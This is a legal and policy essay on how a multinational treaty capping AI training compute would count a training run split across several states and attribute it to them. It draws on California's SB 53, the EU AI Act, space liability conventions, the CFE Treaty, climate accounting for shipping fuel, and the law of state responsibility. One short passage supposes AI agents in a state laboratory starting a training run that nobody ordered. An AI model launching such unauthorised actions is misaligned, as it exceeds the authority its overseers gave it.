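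California's SB 53 regulates models based on who trains them rather than where they are sold. It applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definitions do not mention where the developer or its chips are. A developer that intends to use that much computing power is covered as soon as it starts training, even if it never releases the model. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California might still struggle to enforce the law against a company that does no business there.

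California's SB 53 includes affiliates when calculating revenue but does not mention them when defining computing power. A corporate group that split a run among its subsidiaries could argue that none of them had trained a model above the threshold by itself. A treaty that borrowed California's definition of an affiliate should also apply it when counting FLOP.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that New York changed its law in March 2026 to match California's wording and that an Illinois law uses the same definition. California's definition could change soon, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update it. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

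A run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP could count in full under the existing laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois at the same time. This causes no trouble, because each jurisdiction compares the same total with its own threshold and nobody adds the results. These jurisdictions also rely on the developer's own figures, which, according to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking.

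### What belongs in the total

The run total also depends on which computation counts as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final run of initial training. The AI Act's total also includes fine-tuning and producing artificial training data.

This could change C's position in the example. Suppose C's chips spent the three weeks generating text for the other two sites to train on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this computation counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If the developer generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Under the MIRI draft's definition, generating the text arguably does not count, because C's chips would not be optimising any parameters. On that reading, the run total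 falls to 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the cap, but C has arguably hosted no part of the run.

The guidelines also close a loophole. The three sites could train separate copies of the model without communicating, then average the parameters once at the end, and the developer could say it had carried out three legal runs. When a developer combines models in this way, the Commission counts the computation that went into all of them. A compute limit would need the same rule, or developers could avoid the limit by exchanging updates only once. The resulting model would probably be worse than one trained with regular exchanges, but a developer might accept that if it could not otherwise train the model at all.

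### Testing the total first

If the whole run counts for the cap and the sites matter for everything else, a treaty can use both in order. A combined rule might work like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer estimates the total for all sites. Its home state declares this figure to the technical body, which gives the run an identifying number.
2. The technical body compares the total with the cap. If the total is too high, no party may direct or host any part of the run.
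3. If the total is within the cap, each host state declares its share under the same number and checks that the job stays within it.
4. If the treaty also has national allowances, each state's share counts against its own allowance.

In the example, A would declare 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP and the technical body would reject the run. A would have to stop its company, B and C would have to refuse the job, and D would at most have to supply its export records. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends that domestic law use a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The MIRI cap is a prohibition, but measuring the run first makes sense for both, because a regulator has to know how large a run is before it can decide what anyone should do about it.

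This also partly answers C's complaint that it should not be held responsible for computing it cannot see. The run's total compute determines whether the run is legal, while C's own duties depend on its role as a host. If C declared its share accurately and stopped the job when the technical body told it to, the record would show that C had hosted a quarter of an illegal run, not that C had broken the agreement.

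Attribution depends on a total reported by the developer, which has a reason to understate it. The shares provide a partial check. If the company told A that the total was 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP, the declarations from B and C would already add up to 1.2×10²⁴, and the technical body would notice. But the check has to allow for honest errors. The EU guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so a developer that reported 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP might in good faith use 1.17×10²⁴. A hard cap would need a smaller margin or a requirement to stop when the measured total reached the limit. The check also fails if the developer registers each site as a separate run, because the shares would then be registered under different numbers.

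Some runs have no home state to declare them, because the developer is based outside the agreement or cannot be identified. Hosts could refuse any large job that lacks a number. That seems right for a job on 350 H100s, but the MIRI draft's reporting threshold would also cover much smaller jobs. Cloud companies would have to ask many ordinary customers for paperwork, including universities and small firms in states that had not joined. A treaty could reduce this paperwork by allowing a host to register the run itself when the job was well below the cap and the customer gave a credible total.

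The hardest objection to answer is that, under the combined rule, states would argue about what counts as one run instead of whose run it is. Suppose a company in A trains a model with 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it. Ten companies in ten other states then train it further, one after another, using 0.09×10²⁴ FLOP each, so the final model has taken 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Every step is legal under the MIRI draft, because each round of further training is below the 10²³ FLOP cap on post-training and the draft does not add successive rounds together. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule would not cover these companies, because each uses only a tenth.

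A treaty could instead attach the running total to the model, so that anyone who trained it further would start from the previous figure. SB 53 comes close to this. It counts the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to an earlier model, but its wording does not make clear whether a company must include training that somebody else did. The approach also requires each company to know how much compute its predecessors used, even though it may have no connection to them beyond having downloaded the model.

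## How other treaties assign an activity shared by several states

Nobody has tried any of these counting rules on AI training, but states have had to divide up other activities that cross borders. The rules for satellite launches date from the 1970s and are still in force. In 1999 European and North American states agreed on a way to count tanks but never brought it into force. Climate negotiators have argued for thirty years and still have no rule for assigning the fuel that ships and aircraft burn between countries.

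### Space launches

A company in one country can buy a launch on a second country's rocket from a site in a third. If the satellite falls on a town, the victims need to know which government will pay. The 1972 Liability Convention and the 1975 Registration Convention both use the term "launching State" to identify that government. Under the Registration Convention, as printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1979), a state qualifies if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A single satellite can therefore have several launching States.

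Article V of the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable for any damage it causes, so the injured state can demand the full amount from any of them. Suppose three states launch a satellite together and it does $90 million of damage. The injured state could claim all $90 million from the one that only provided the launch site. That state would then have to recover the others' shares from them. The three can agree in advance how to split the cost, but their agreement does not limit what the injured state can claim from each.

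For damage on the ground, the injured state does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty had already established liability without explicitly requiring fault or even a wrongful act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*. But if two states' space objects collide and a third state suffers damage, the two states divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was to blame.

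Several states, called launching States, may be liable for a satellite, but only one registers it. They must agree which of them will do so, and that state informs the UN Secretary-General. Hobe, who writes on space law, explains that registration extends a state's jurisdiction to an object outside its territory, as it does for ships and aircraft. The Registration Convention (text published by NTI) also allows the launching States to make separate agreements about jurisdiction.

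These rules have lasted, but states have rarely had to use them. The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite alone, so the case did not test joint liability.

A compute treaty could use the same structure. In the example run, A, B and C would all count as "training states" because each hosts part of the run, and A would also count because its company directs it. D would not, because exporting chips is like selling rocket parts, which does not make a state a launching State. One of the three would register the run, so the technical body would have a single entry for it, but all three could still be answerable for the whole run. The definition would need one change. It refers to a state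 that procures a launch, but A's government has procured nothing, so a compute treaty would have to refer instead to the state whose company directs the run.

The comparison is weakest for State C. A government can hardly overlook a rocket launch from its territory and knows that rockets are dangerous, so it seems fair to make it pay even if it took every precaution. C's government, however, may know only that a foreign customer has rented 250 chips. A satellite also remains a single object that other states can track from the ground, however many states helped to launch it, whereas nobody can identify C's quarter of a model by looking at its data centre.

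Registration would also achieve less for a training run than for a satellite. It gives one state jurisdiction over a satellite, which is outside every state's territory. But the chips in B are already under B's jurisdiction, and registering the run in A would not allow A's officials to switch them off. The Liability Convention mainly provides compensation after an accident, whereas a compute limit is supposed to stop the run before it does any damage.

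### Tanks on foreign soil

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited the heavy weapons that states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It entered into force in November 1992 and eventually had 30 parties (NTI, 1990). The original limits applied to two groups of states, which made little sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, so in 1999 the parties signed a revised version that gave each state its own limits.

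OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) sets two kinds of limits. A national ceiling covers a state's own equipment anywhere in the treaty area, including equipment stationed abroad. A territorial ceiling covers the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, including those of foreign forces it has allowed in. An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the United States' national ceiling and Germany's territorial ceiling.

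| State | National ceiling for tanks | Territorial ceiling for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| Hungary | 835 | 835 |
| United States | 1,812 | none |

Germany could have owned 3,444 tanks and hosted 1,260 foreign ones. Luxembourg could not have owned any but could have hosted 143. Hungary could have hosted foreign tanks only if it kept fewer than 835 of its own. The United States has no territory in the treaty area, so it needed only a national ceiling.

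Each tank in this system counts once against its owner's national ceiling and once against the territorial ceiling where it is located. The national ceilings for tanks add up to 35,574 and the territorial ceilings to 36,217. The totals are close because they cover the same tanks.

The revised treaty also bound both governments involved in a foreign deployment. The host had to give explicit consent in advance and keep the total on its territory below the ceiling, and the sending state had to limit what it stationed there. Under Article IV, each item had to have a party that accounted for and controlled it, and a party that could not exercise its authority would not be released from its obligations for that reason alone.

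Several of these ideas would suit a compute treaty with national allowances. One set of accounts would record training that a state's companies direct, and the other would record training on its territory. The example run would appear as follows, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| State | Training its companies direct | Training it hosts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

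C could have a small allowance for directing training and a larger one for hosting it, much like Luxembourg with its tanks. Separate allowances would also make shell companies less useful. If the developer in A set up a subsidiary in another state to direct the run, the run would count against that state's allowance for directing training, but it would still count against the hosts' allowances. The rule on consent would require B and C to approve a foreign-directed run before it started. And if the treaty copied the language on a state's inability to exercise authority, A could not excuse itself merely because its company's chips were abroad.

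The two sets of accounts would not replace a cap on each run, because the parts of a training run split among three countries produce one model, whereas tanks split among three countries remain separate groups.

A compute treaty should also avoid copying the exceptions in the revised CFE Treaty, which let states exceed their territorial ceilings for exercises and temporary deployments, in most cases by up to 153 tanks. Tanks in transit did not count against a country's territorial ceiling if they stayed no more than 21 days and would not put their final destination over its own ceiling. This is sensible for tanks, because the threat leaves with them. The example training run takes about 23 days, so with 10% more chips the developer could finish it within 21. The model would still exist even if the chips then went back to ordinary work.

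Nobody knows how well the two ceilings would have worked, because the revised treaty never entered into force. The United States would not ratify it until Russia kept its commitments to Georgia and Moldova about Russian forces on their territory. A statement by the Russian parliament in the Dutch Treaty Database urged the remaining parties to ratify without delay. In July 2007 Russia said it would suspend the original treaty, and it withdrew completely in November 2023. The method of counting does not seem to have caused the failure. But the system depends on host and sending states cooperating, and the dispute over Russian troops is a reason to doubt that they would.

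Tanks are also much easier to count than computation. According to NTI, the CFE Treaty gave parties the right to inspect one another's sites and to check compliance by satellite and other technical means, and it prohibited concealment that would interfere with those means. A tank normally belongs to one army and can be in only one place at a time. An inspector could likewise visit B's data centre and count 350 H100s, so the CFE system might work well for chips. But the inspector could not count 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP, because the chips look the same whichever customer they are working for and the operations leave no physical trace there.

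### Fuel for ships and aircraft

Climate treaties offer the closest parallel to the accounting problem, because many of their targets apply to a country's total emissions. Emissions from a ship on the high seas do not obviously belong in any country's total. A ship's ownership and operation can also be more complicated than the example run. UNFCCC (1996), a note by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, describes how a company in one country may own a ship registered in a second, while a manager in a third operates it with a crew hired through an agency in a fourth.

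The secretariat set out eight options for allocating these emissions in UNFCCC's *Communications from Parties Included in Annex I to the Convention* (1996). Several have close counterparts among the rules for counting a training run:

| Link between the emissions and a state | Main difficulty | Counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the fuel | An aircraft can take on extra fuel elsewhere | Where the developer rents the chips |
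| Nationality of the company, operator or registration | Airlines can merge, lease aircraft or move their base | Home state of the developer or chip owner |
| Departure or destination of the journey | States would have to share detailed data | Where the developer coordinates the run or releases the model |
| National space where the emissions occur | No state is responsible for the high seas | Where the chips operate |
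| Share of all national emissions | It ignores who made the journey | A share of all cross-border training, in proportion to domestic training |

The remaining options were to allocate nothing or to allocate emissions based on the passengers and cargo. The secretariat suggested several tests for choosing an option, including whether a state could control the emissions allocated to it, whether it could get precise enough data, and whether the method was fair. These tests favor different options. Fuel sales are easy to record, but the country that sells the fuel does not run the ship. An airline's home government can regulate it more easily, but the airline may be able to move to another country.

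Any choice would also have hurt some countries far more than others. Emissions from international transport fuel equalled 24% of national carbon dioxide emissions in the Netherlands but less than 1% in the United States. Most of the Dutch figure came from ship fuel. A rule based on fuel sales would therefore have made the Netherlands responsible for a large amount of emissions from other countries' trade. States that host many data centres for foreign developers would have the same complaint about a rule based on the location of the chips.

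In December 1996 the negotiators kept five of the eight options for assigning emissions from international aviation and shipping to countries for further work, according to UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, a record of the convention's scientific advisory body. They did not agree on any of them. A year later the Kyoto Protocol called on developed countries to limit these emissions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The subject stayed on the advisory body's agenda, and in November 2025 the negotiators agreed to continue discussing it at the next session.

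Countries report emissions from fuel used in international aviation and shipping, but negotiators settled only who should measure these emissions, not who should reduce them. The country where the fuel is sold has to estimate the emissions but leaves them out of its national total, according to an international scientific assessment of aviation available from GRID-Arendal. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* confirms that they are therefore also outside developed countries' commitments under the convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

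A better formula might not have ended the deadlock. Negotiators also disagree about whether rich countries should have heavier duties than poor ones, and a draft text in UNFCCC (2024) still had wording on this principle in brackets, meaning states had not agreed on it. Because an allocation rule decides which states bear the burden, it is hard to treat as a technical detail.

### What happened at ICAO and the IMO

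Moving the problem of international transport emissions to specialised agencies did not produce quick results. About a decade after the Kyoto Protocol, the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft concluded that developed countries had not limited or reduced these emissions.

In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA, a scheme that requires airlines to buy credits for emissions above a baseline. The credits pay for reductions elsewhere, and the scheme does not cap what aircraft emit. Third World Network reports that a month after the agreement, many developing countries insisted that the climate convention was still the main forum for the issue. CORSIA avoids the old argument about assigning emissions to national totals because airlines have the duty to buy credits.

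The IMO already had efficiency rules for ships, but agreeing on a price for emissions has taken longer. In April 2025 it approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, with a fuel standard and a charge on emissions, but in October its members postponed adoption for a year. They did not vote on it this December either. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that members will negotiate a new text next April, aiming to bring the rules into force in 2029. The United States and Saudi Arabia are among the opponents of a mandatory charge.

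World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and notes that most supported the core design. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new basis for negotiation as weaker than the measures agreed in 2025. Regional rules have continued to develop, and Gao reports that shipowners want the IMO's measures to replace them so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions. Double counting has therefore returned as a problem for companies, although states never agreed on how to count emissions.

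### Leaving cross-border training out of the totals

A compute treaty that copied the climate convention's compromise would be worse than one with an imperfect counting rule. A, B and C would each report their part of the example run, but none of it would count against anyone's limit. Ships have to cross borders to carry international trade, but a developer could add a small foreign site just to have its run treated as international. The treaty would therefore encourage multi-country runs, which are the hardest to monitor.

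Rules that apply directly to ships or airlines are a better model, and they support comparing a training run's total compute with the limit before dividing that total among states. States would still have to give the technical body the power to make that comparison, and the experience of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) suggests that a few large states can delay such an agreement for years.

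Counting emissions in the national space where they occur failed for shipping because it leaves out the high seas, but it would work better for data centres, which are normally on some state's territory. Electricity is a closer comparison than shipping, because a power station in one country may supply customers in another. The usual rule counts the station's emissions where it generates the power. In its 1996 notes, the secretariat considered an alternative in which the two countries agree to move the emissions to the consuming country's account. Under a national allowance, A and B could do the same with B's 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP without changing the combined total, but they would have to use the same figures. Denmark adjusted its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions by about 12% for imported electricity, while other countries made no such adjustment.

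Aviation emissions are also easier to measure than the computing used in a training run. Burning a kilogram of aviation fuel produces about 3,155 grams of carbon dioxide, so sales records are enough to estimate total emissions, and the effect on the climate is the same whichever flights burned the fuel. Adding up the chip-hours in every data centre would similarly give a rough figure for all the world's AI computing, but applying a cap to each run requires knowing which chip-hours went into the same model.

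## When a state is legally responsible for a training run, alone or with others

A counting rule would determine how much of a training run counts toward each state's total, but a large amount does not prove that a state has broken the agreement. Whether it has depends on the law of state responsibility, the general rules on breaches of international obligations. States can replace these rules with special ones in a particular treaty, as they did for damage caused by satellites.

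The standard text is a set of articles from 2001, which the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, published with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but *Treaty-Following AI*, a law paper about agreements on advanced AI, notes that governments and courts widely accept them as an authoritative statement of customary law.

Article 1 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, an action or failure to act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. The articles do not generally require bad intent, so a state that agreed to a compute cap and exceeded it by mistake has still breached its obligation.

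Attribution is the harder condition to meet under a compute limit, because companies do most large training runs. A treaty between states does not bind companies, so a company cannot breach it. Companies have duties only under the domestic laws that each state passes to carry out the treaty.

### Conduct that counts as the state's own

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in an official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, armed forces and regional governments. When Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that Arizona's governor had to respect the international obligations of the United States. A national government therefore could not excuse a run above the cap on the grounds that one of its provinces carried it out. Under Article 7, officials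 who exceed their authority or ignore their instructions still act for the state, as long as they act in an official capacity.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that exercise governmental authority under the state's law. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its policing is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. If a party to a compute treaty empowered a private auditor to approve training runs, the approvals would be acts of the state. A developer's training run would not become one just because the developer held a government licence, since a licence permits an activity without delegating public power.

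Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the obligation. General influence over a company does not make everything the company does an act of the state.

Article 11 applies when a state adopts private conduct as its own. In 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ did not attribute the original seizure to Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation became an act of Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. Verbal approval alone is normally not enough, so a government would not adopt an illegal training run just by congratulating the company. It probably would if it took over the run halfway through and ordered the engineers to continue.

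### How much control a state needs

Courts have disagreed about what "control" means in Article 8. The ICJ set the stricter test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped plan their operations. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to attribute all of the contras' abuses to the United States because Nicaragua had not shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

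In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, because some of the charges depended on it. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. Besides supplying money and equipment, the state had to take part in planning and supervising the group's military operations, but it did not have to direct each one. Yugoslavia met this test for the Bosnian Serb forces.

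The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the two judgments, pointing out that the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which laws of war applied. In 2007 the ICJ confirmed the stricter test in the Bosnian Genocide case. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had given those forces extensive financial and military support, but the ICJ found that they were not completely dependent on Serbia, so it could not treat them as equivalent to a state organ. It also found no proof that Serbia had given instructions for the killings or effectively controlled them. It rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility because that test would hold states responsible for acts too loosely connected to them.

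The stricter test is therefore the safer guide for a compute treaty. The looser test, overall control, would be hard to extend to a technology company, because the tribunal developed it for groups with a military hierarchy, whose members a state can supervise through their commanders.

### Four developers

In the first case, a private company in State A directs the example run of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP. Even if A's government had subsidised the company's electricity, bought its earlier models and inspected its offices, the run would not be A's act. The United States supported the contras more heavily than this, and that was still not enough to attribute their acts to it.

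If a state laboratory directs the run, A has itself conducted a run above the cap, because the laboratory is an organ of A under Article 4. This holds even though 60% of the computation took place in B and C, because attribution depends on who acts for the state, not where their machines are. It also holds if the laboratory's director had permission for only 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP. An employee who secretly used the laboratory's account to train a model for a private business might be acting in a private capacity, though it would be hard to argue that a run on 1,000 chips was one person's private project.

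A laboratory might also leave the work to AI agents, which could start a run that nobody had ordered. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the existing rules can be read to cover agents a state deploys, either as organs or as entities with governmental authority, although the drafters of the 2001 articles had humans in mind. Nuno Marques, who writes about AI in cyber operations, argues that a state answers for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deploying such systems, however many engineers and contractors helped build them. The laboratory's case seems to need neither argument, because its staff are already part of a state organ and they gave the agent access to 1,000 chips without a limit.

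A company under a government contract is the hardest case to decide, and the answer depends on what the government ordered. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 2×10²⁴ FLOP. A ministry that ordered this model would have instructed the company to break the cap, even if the contract never mentioned FLOP. If the ministry asked only for a good translation system and the company chose to train a model that large, the run would probably not be the state's act. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully. But if the ministry effectively controlled the work, for example by approving each stage of training, the run would be attributable to the state even if the company ignored an instruction about its size.

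The last developer uses a data centre owned by a sovereign fund, which is a state's investment fund. Suppose the fund belongs to State B and the data centre supplies B's 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP. International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The tribunal that heard claims between Iran and the United States refused to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the government had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

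The fund's ordinary rental business would not be B's act, but renting to this customer could be if a minister ordered the fund to accept it. Even then, B would have hosted 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP, and whether hosting part of a run counts as conducting it would still need to be decided. Courts can also disregard the separate legal status of a company that a state uses for evasion, so B could not safely set up a subsidiary just to host the parts of a run it did not want attributed to it.

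### Answering for a failure to stop the run

For private developers, the duty in Article IV of the MIRI draft not to "permit" a run avoids most of these difficulties, because the relevant conduct becomes the government's failure to stop the company's training. Regulators and licensing officials are state organs, so their inaction is attributable to the state under Article 4 of the ILC Articles on State Responsibility, without any need to show that the state controlled the company.

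International courts have often reasoned this way. The ICJ found that Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran before it adopted the occupation as its own. In the Srebrenica case, the court held that Serbia was not responsible for committing genocide but had breached its separate duty to try to prevent it.

The ICJ took the same approach to private companies in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges say that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the necessary regulatory measures to limit private emissions, in a passage reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the private conduct need not be attributed to the state. The same reasoning applies to a developer's FLOP. The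 opinion is not binding, but it would be an obvious authority for a state complaining about A's weak supervision.

A state in this position is responsible for its own failure, and the wording of its duty determines what counts as a failure. The International Law Commission notes that duties to prevent an event usually require best efforts, not guaranteed prevention. B and C would rely heavily on this due diligence standard. A duty to "not permit" a run seems to fit the standard, because a government can hardly permit a run that it did not know about and could not have discovered. A duty to "ensure that no run takes place" would be closer to a guarantee.

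The date of the breach matters too. In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia committed a wrongful act when it dammed the Danube, not while it was building the works to divert the river, because it could still have abandoned the project. On that reasoning, buying chips and preparing data for the example run would not break the cap. The run would break it on passing 10²⁴ FLOP, because the developer could still stop before then. At a steady pace, that would happen on about day 12 of 23, when A's chips had performed 0.4×10²⁴ FLOP, B's 0.35×10²⁴ and C's 0.25×10²⁴. A might already have broken its duty to report the run and get approval, which is one reason to have such a duty.

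If the wrongful event is the training, the breach would presumably continue until day 23 and then end, although the model would still exist. Drafters who want the model deleted should include an explicit requirement in the treaty. If only B deleted its copy, very little would change, because A and C would still have theirs.

### Helping another state

The general rule is that each state answers for its own wrongful acts. Article 16 is a partial exception for a state that helps another to commit one. It has three requirements:

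- The helping state knows the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful.
- It gives the help with a view to facilitating that act, and the help contributes significantly to it.
- The act would also be wrongful if the helping state had committed it.

Military bases are the nearest precedent for data centres. In 1986 American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya, and Libya accused the United Kingdom of sharing responsibility for the raid. The British government replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. It did not rely on the argument that a host has no responsibility for what another state does from its territory.

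Suppose A's state laboratory directs the example run and B's government offers it a national computing centre, knowing that the total will be twice the cap. B would probably be responsible under Article 16, because its 35% of the computation is a significant contribution and it is bound by the same rule as A. B might answer that it wanted rental income and did not care about the cap. This argument has some force because, although the article's text mentions only knowledge, the commentary adds that the helping state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. C has a simpler defence if its officials thought they were hosting an ordinary job of 0.5×10²⁴ FLOP, because they would then have lacked the necessary knowledge.

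Article 16 covers much less when the developer is private, because it concerns help to another state. A's wrongful act would then be its failure to supervise the company. Renting chips to the company helps the run but does not obviously contribute to that failure. An agreement meant to stop hosts from assisting foreign companies therefore needs to prohibit such assistance expressly, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft does for banned research.

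### Several states responsible for one act

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible but cannot recover more than its total loss. The clearest case for a training run would be a laboratory that A, B and C operate jointly. If the laboratory has no separate legal personality, its conduct is attributable to all three, and each has conducted a run of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, regardless of its share of the chips.

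The main precedent is the ICJ's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992). Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly held authority over Nauru under a UN trusteeship, but in practice Australia administered it. Phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Nauru later sued Australia alone for the cost of restoring the areas mined before July 1967.

Australia objected that Nauru could not sue only one of three partners. It also relied on a rule from the 1954 Monetary Gold case, in which Italy claimed gold that belonged to Albania's national bank and that German forces had taken from Rome during the war. The ICJ refused to decide the claim because it would first have had to decide whether Albania, which was not taking part, had wronged Italy. Under this rule, the court will not decide a case if it must first judge the legality of an absent state's conduct.

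The judges rejected Australia's objection by nine votes to four. They accepted that a finding against Australia might have implications for the other two governments, but they could decide on Australia's responsibility without first deciding on theirs. The case settled in 1993, so the court never ruled on whether Australia would have owed all of the compensation or only part. Space law settles this question by making states jointly and severally liable, but no equally clear rule applies to states in general.

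The difference between the two cases would affect how a treaty party should frame a complaint. Suppose State E accuses B of aiding A's state laboratory, and A has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court would have to find that A broke the agreement before it could hold B responsible for helping, so the claim might fail at the outset. If E instead accuses B of failing to prevent prohibited training on B's own territory, the judges need to establish how many FLOP the run used in all three states, which is a question of fact. They need not decide whether A acted lawfully. Similarly, in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that another state had laid. A duty on each host is therefore easier to enforce in court than a rule about complicity.

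### Proposals for shared responsibility

The 2001 articles have little on what happens when several states contribute to the same damage. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) offers fifteen principles to fill that gap. They are the work of scholars and mix existing law with new interpretations of it. Each responsible state would be liable for full reparation of an indivisible injury unless its contribution was negligible. A state that paid could then seek a share from the others.

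The principles would also make it easier to hold host states responsible for assistance. A helping state would be responsible if it knew "or should have known" the circumstances, whereas under the commentary to Article 16 a state that was unaware of them is not responsible. This difference might decide whether C is responsible, since its government may not know about the chips in A and B but might have learned of them by asking the customer.

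*On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) argues that the guiding principle on single wrongful acts makes already complex law more complex. Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticises the principles from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law. A court could borrow from the principles, but B and C would be entitled to reply that they had never agreed to them.

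A more basic difficulty in applying the principles to a compute cap is that a run above the cap may cause no injury as Nollkaemper and colleagues define it. Their definition covers material and non-material damage but excludes "legal injury", meaning the mere fact that a state has broken its obligation. A developer could, for example, finish the model and delete it the next day without causing any damage. The participating states might each be responsible for breaking the agreement, but there would be no indivisible damage for them to share.

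If the model did cause damage, for example because somebody used it to attack State E's power grid, the principles would become more useful, because they would treat the computation in the three states as cumulative contributions to damage that resulted from their combined conduct. But E would still have to connect the damage to the breach, and the developer might argue that a model trained with a legal 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP could have done the same. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries for ways around such problems, including strict liability and pooled compensation funds. These could help a victim get compensation, but they would not determine which governments had violated a cap.

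### When every part is below the cap

That leaves the original example, in which a private company in A directs the run and each state's part is below the cap. Has anyone breached Article IV?

The argument that all three states are in breach starts from the reading of Article IV that makes each state responsible for the whole run. A could have stopped the company. B and C had authority over the chips on their territory and jurisdiction over a foreign company's use of them. On this view, each state failed to perform a complete duty of its own, so each committed a full breach rather than a third of one.

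In the Bosnian Genocide judgment, the ICJ held that a state cannot excuse a failure to prevent genocide by showing that its own efforts would have been insufficient, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The duty to prevent genocide is far more serious than a compute cap, but the same reasoning applies to any duty that several states hold at the same time. It would therefore count against B if B argued that closing its data centre would have been pointless because A and C would have continued.

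The run would have reached 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP without A's contribution, 1.3×10²⁴ without B's and 1.5×10²⁴ without C's, all above the cap. If a state were responsible only when the run would have been legal without its contribution, none of the three would be responsible, even though together they made the breach possible. Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss a better test: whether a contribution is a necessary part of some combination that is sufficient for the result. C passes this test because B and C together exceed the cap and B alone does not.

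The argument that no state has breached the article relies on the other reading, under which each state is responsible only for its part. On that reading, no rule of general law makes the lawful conduct of several states wrongful because the total is too large. Article 15 allows courts to combine a series of acts, but only acts by one state, under an obligation that defines them "in aggregate" as wrongful. It could apply to a state that hosted ten small jobs belonging to one run, but it does not combine B's conduct with C's. Article 47 does not combine their conduct either, because it applies only to states that are already responsible. The 2020 principles go further than existing law in several places, but they too require a breach by each state.

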